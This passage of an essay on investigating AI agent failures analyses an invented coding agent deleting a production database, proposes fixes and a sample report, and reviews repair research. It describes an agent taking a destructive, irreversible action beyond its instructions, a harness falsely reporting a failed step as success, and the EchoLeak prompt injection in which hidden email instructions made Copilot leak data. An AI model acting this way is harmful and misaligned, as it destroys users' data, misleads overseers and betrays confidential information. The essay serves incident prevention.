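| The token permitted deletion (P) | Contextual factor: more access than the task needed |
| No confirmation step existed (A) | System factor: scaffolding |
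| The database's name was ambiguous | Contextual factor: unclear information |

The last row is easy to overlook because the equation for the deletion has no term for the name. Yet a name such as "customers-live" might have stopped the model. The name would therefore count as a fifth condition, and changing it could be one of the easier repairs. Some entries in the table are debatable. Ezell and colleagues accept that the line between system and context can blur, and they advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a corrective action.

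They also specify the information that investigators need:

- **Activity logs** should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, and not only the conversation that the user saw.
- **System documentation and access** includes the exact versions and settings, a log of recent changes and, for serious incidents, enough access to run the same configuration again.
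- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors or changes in the tool's state.

In the database case, only a record of what the scaffold sent to the model after compaction would show that the rule was missing.

Ezell and colleagues had no such records when they applied their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the instructions or block the disclosure, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would start with the model's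 inputs and written reasoning, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its output.

Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask. But they also report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing. An investigator who starts two months after an incident may therefore have no model inputs to examine.

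Official forms vary in how much room they leave for findings like these. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents includes the question "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's proposed framework lets the reporter say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. An investigator could still answer the Commission's question with a cut set.

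### Choosing what to fix

An engineer who knows the path sets can choose among them without deciding which condition deserves the most blame. It makes sense to compare what each fix costs, what side effects it has, how many other failures it would prevent, and whether it would still work with another model. For the invented case, the comparison might look like this:

| Fix | Cost | Side effects | Other failures prevented | With another model |
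|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model that asks when unsure (M) | High if it needs retraining | More interruptions, and perhaps worse results on other tasks | Careless actions of many kinds | Needs new tests |
| Keep standing rules out of compaction (C) | Low | Uses some of the context window at every step | Loss of any standing rule | Works if the model follows rules |
| Limit the token to test databases (P) | Low | The agent can't do legitimate work on production | Any damage to production through this token | Still works |
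| Require confirmation before deletion (A) | Low | People may start approving requests out of habit | Other unwanted deletions | Still works if people read the requests |
| Give live databases clear names | Low, unless other software relies on the old names | Few | Mistakes by people too | Works if the model heeds names |

Most companies would probably limit the token's permissions first, because that takes little work and protects production from this agent whatever the model does. A company whose agents have to work on production would need a different fix.

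The third criterion, how many other failures a fix would prevent, is easier to judge from several incidents together. Suppose the same company had two more failures. In one, a tool's documentation named the wrong folder (T), and the agent used its broad token to delete a backup, so the cut set is {T, P}. In the other, compaction dropped an instruction not to email customers, and the model sent the emails without asking anyone, so the cut set is {M, C, A}. No single fix would have prevented all three failures, but a narrower token would have prevented two of them. A narrower token with either a confirmation step or a repair to compaction would have prevented all three.

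Path sets contain only changes that prevent the failure, so investigators should also consider changes that limit the damage, such as Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might fail. A backup that the agent's token couldn't delete would not have prevented the deletion, but would have made it far less serious. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can provide an "undo" button afterwards if the action destroyed what was needed to reverse it.

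### Evidence from automatic repair

HarnessFix, a system from Chen and colleagues, repaired an agent's harness without anyone having to settle whether the model or the scaffold was more to blame. The agent had to request a payment in a simulated app. The model left the recipient's email address out of the request, although it had read documentation that listed the address as required. The harness caught the resulting error but didn't pass it on. Instead, it recorded the step as a success and let the agent declare the task complete. The repaired harness reports the error and requires evidence that the payment request exists before it accepts the task as finished. The model may still omit the address, but the agent now has a chance to correct the mistake.

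HarnessFix first groups similar failures so that it doesn't change the harness because of a one-off failure. It then edits only the relevant parts of the harness and tests the new version on separate tasks. It keeps an edit only if the targeted failure becomes less common and the agent can still do nearly everything it could before.

Chen and colleagues tried this with five models on four benchmarks. Success rates rose in all 20 combinations, by 5.9 to 18.4 percentage points and by 11.1 on average. Some of the tests were small. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-5 mini's gain of 8.9 points was about three more tasks out of 34.

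HarnessFix raised GPT-5 mini's success rate on GAIA, the set of practical questions for AI assistants, from 43.3% to 61.7% with the check for side effects, but only to 55.6% without it. When HarnessFix could change only the prompts, success reached 50.6%, so most of the improvement depended on changes to the rest of the harness.

To find out whether the repairs would survive a change of model, Chen and colleagues took the harness that HarnessFix had repaired using GPT-5 mini and ran four other models in it. The gains on GAIA, in percentage points, were:

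| Model | Main experiment | Harness repaired using GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.5 | 8.9 |

The main experiment appears to have used repairs based on each model's own failures. If so, about 30% to 60% of the benefit carried over. Some repairs fixed flaws that had hurt every model, while others probably suited one model's behavior. A team that changes its model should therefore retest its old fixes, even those that changed only the scaffold.

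In *Dittany*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) go further and repair a run while it is still in progress. Their software turns the user's request into a list of requirements, checks which ones the agents have not met, and keeps any results that are still usable. In one example, a user wants a family trip for at most $3,000. One agent finds lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each record is valid, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Dittany keeps the route and the transport and requests cheaper lodging that still suits the family, without having to determine which choice was the mistake.

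Across 9,000 tasks, Dittany raised accuracy from 58.0% to 84.8% and used about 18% more tokens, the units of text that determine much of a model's cost. About one in eight of the failures it reported was a false alarm, and it missed about one in five real ones. The method also needs requirements that software can check. It would have protected the database only if "do not touch production" had been one of its requirements.

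### A short report on the deleted database

A report on the invented case could fit on a page or two. The figures and version numbers here are invented as well.

> **Outcome.** On 3 March, a coding agent deleted the production database while removing old test databases. The platform team restored the previous night's backup, but customers lost eleven hours of changes.
>
> **Configuration.** The agent ran version 4.2 of the model in version 2.8 of the scaffold, with the standard prompt and automatic compaction. Its token could delete any database in the account. It had taken 212 actions since the last human input. The deletion took effect at once, with no confirmation step and no way to undo it.
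>
> **Joint conditions.** Four conditions together were enough for the deletion: the model went ahead when unsure, compaction had dropped the rule about production, the token permitted deletion, and nothing required confirmation. Removing any one of them would have prevented it.
>
> **Tests.** The investigators restored the context from just before the deletion and ran the agent on copies of the databases, 50 times for each version:

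| Change | Runs that deleted the production copy |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Rule restored | 0 |
| More cautious model | 2 |
| Token limited to test databases | 0 |

> There were no deletions in 50 runs with the rule restored, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The investigators did not test the confirmation step, because its effect depends on the person who confirms. They tested one replacement model, and only from the saved context onwards. Several factors contributed to the deletion. The developer could not see that the summary had dropped her rule, and the database's name did not show that customers were using it. The scaffold team expected operators to restrict tokens, while the platform team expected the scaffold to ask before deleting.

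| Action | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit agents' tokens to test databases | Platform team | Try to delete a protected dummy database with each new token and confirm that the server refuses |
| Store standing rules outside the text that compaction rewrites | Scaffold team | Force a compaction in every release test and look for the rules in the model's next input |
| Require approval for deletions, with a clear label on live databases | Scaffold team | Reject a test request and confirm that nothing happens |
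| Add the saved context to the tests for new models | Operator of the agent | Run it 50 times before each model change and investigate any deletion |

The findings in this report don't depend on whether the model or the scaffold was more to blame. Readers can see that a more cautious model deleted the database far less often in the same context, and they can also see what difference the lost rule made. If a later investigator tests another model and finds that it never deletes the database, that result can be added to the table as a new row without changing the others.

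The check on the approval step uses a distinction from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* between a review that can stop an action and one that only records an objection. A confirmation window is of little use if the command runs even when the developer declines it.

### Accountability

A critic could object that a list of factors spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody is accountable. Some reports do this, making thirty recommendations with no names attached.

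An investigation report should separate its explanation of the failure from the actions it assigns. The explanation can include as many conditions as the evidence supports. Each action should have one owner and a check that someone else can repeat. The owner can't pass the action on by pointing out that other conditions also mattered. In the example report, the platform team has to narrow the tokens' permissions even though a more cautious model would also have saved the data. Naming a single cause can weaken accountability more than listing several. If the report had blamed only the model, the platform team would have had no reason to change anything.

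Owners also need the power to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises assigning responsibility "only where control exists". A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can test new versions, report the failure to the developer or choose another model. The last action in the example therefore belongs to the agent's operator. When nobody in the investigation controls a condition, the report should state this and assign someone who can compensate for it to do so.

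Assigning actions doesn't settle who should pay for the lost data or whether anybody should be disciplined. Courts and employers need separate procedures for those questions, and contracts or professional duties may matter more in them than path sets. An employee who deliberately ignored a rule about tokens is still responsible even if an investigator listed three other conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the agent. They also note that the people harmed often never used the agent, so a report written only for the teams involved may not reach the people who most deserve an explanation.

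Another weak point is that, according to Ezell and colleagues, developers have poor incentives to share their findings. The researchers suggest releasing part of the data publicly or reporting trends to oversight bodies. Without a measure like these, an owner who misses a deadline is accountable only to colleagues.

### Do these methods prevent repeat failures?

The case for reporting joint conditions and contributing factors rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other industries. Sidhu and colleagues say that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage and that no widely adopted system collects near misses, so nobody can easily count how often a failure almost happened again.

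Leveson observes in *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* that major accidents with similar systemic causes keep occurring. This suggests that people learn too little from the usual investigations, but doesn't show that they would learn more from CAST. Red Hat calls CAST "tested by practice", which is an endorsement, not a measurement. The blog Entropic Thoughts recommends analysing fewer accidents in greater depth, because a shallow analysis tends to treat only symptoms. That is plausible, but a company that follows this advice will leave some incidents unexamined, and it has no figures for judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

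HarnessFix and Dittany measure success on benchmark tasks. Their results can show that a repair helps an agent complete more tasks of the same kind, but not whether a company that wrote better reports had fewer databases deleted the following year.

A direct test would randomly assign each incident to a report that names a single cause or one that lists joint conditions with assigned actions, then count repeat failures. If 30% of failures recurred after single-cause reports and 20% after joint-condition reports, the test would need about 290 incidents in each group, based on the formula used earlier for comparing failure rates. Few companies have that many serious incidents, so several would have to pool their records.

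They would also have to agree on what counts as a repeat, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If an agent with a narrow token later deletes a test database that somebody still needed, one company might record a new failure and another a repeat. Cut sets would help because investigators could at least see which conditions the two deletions shared.
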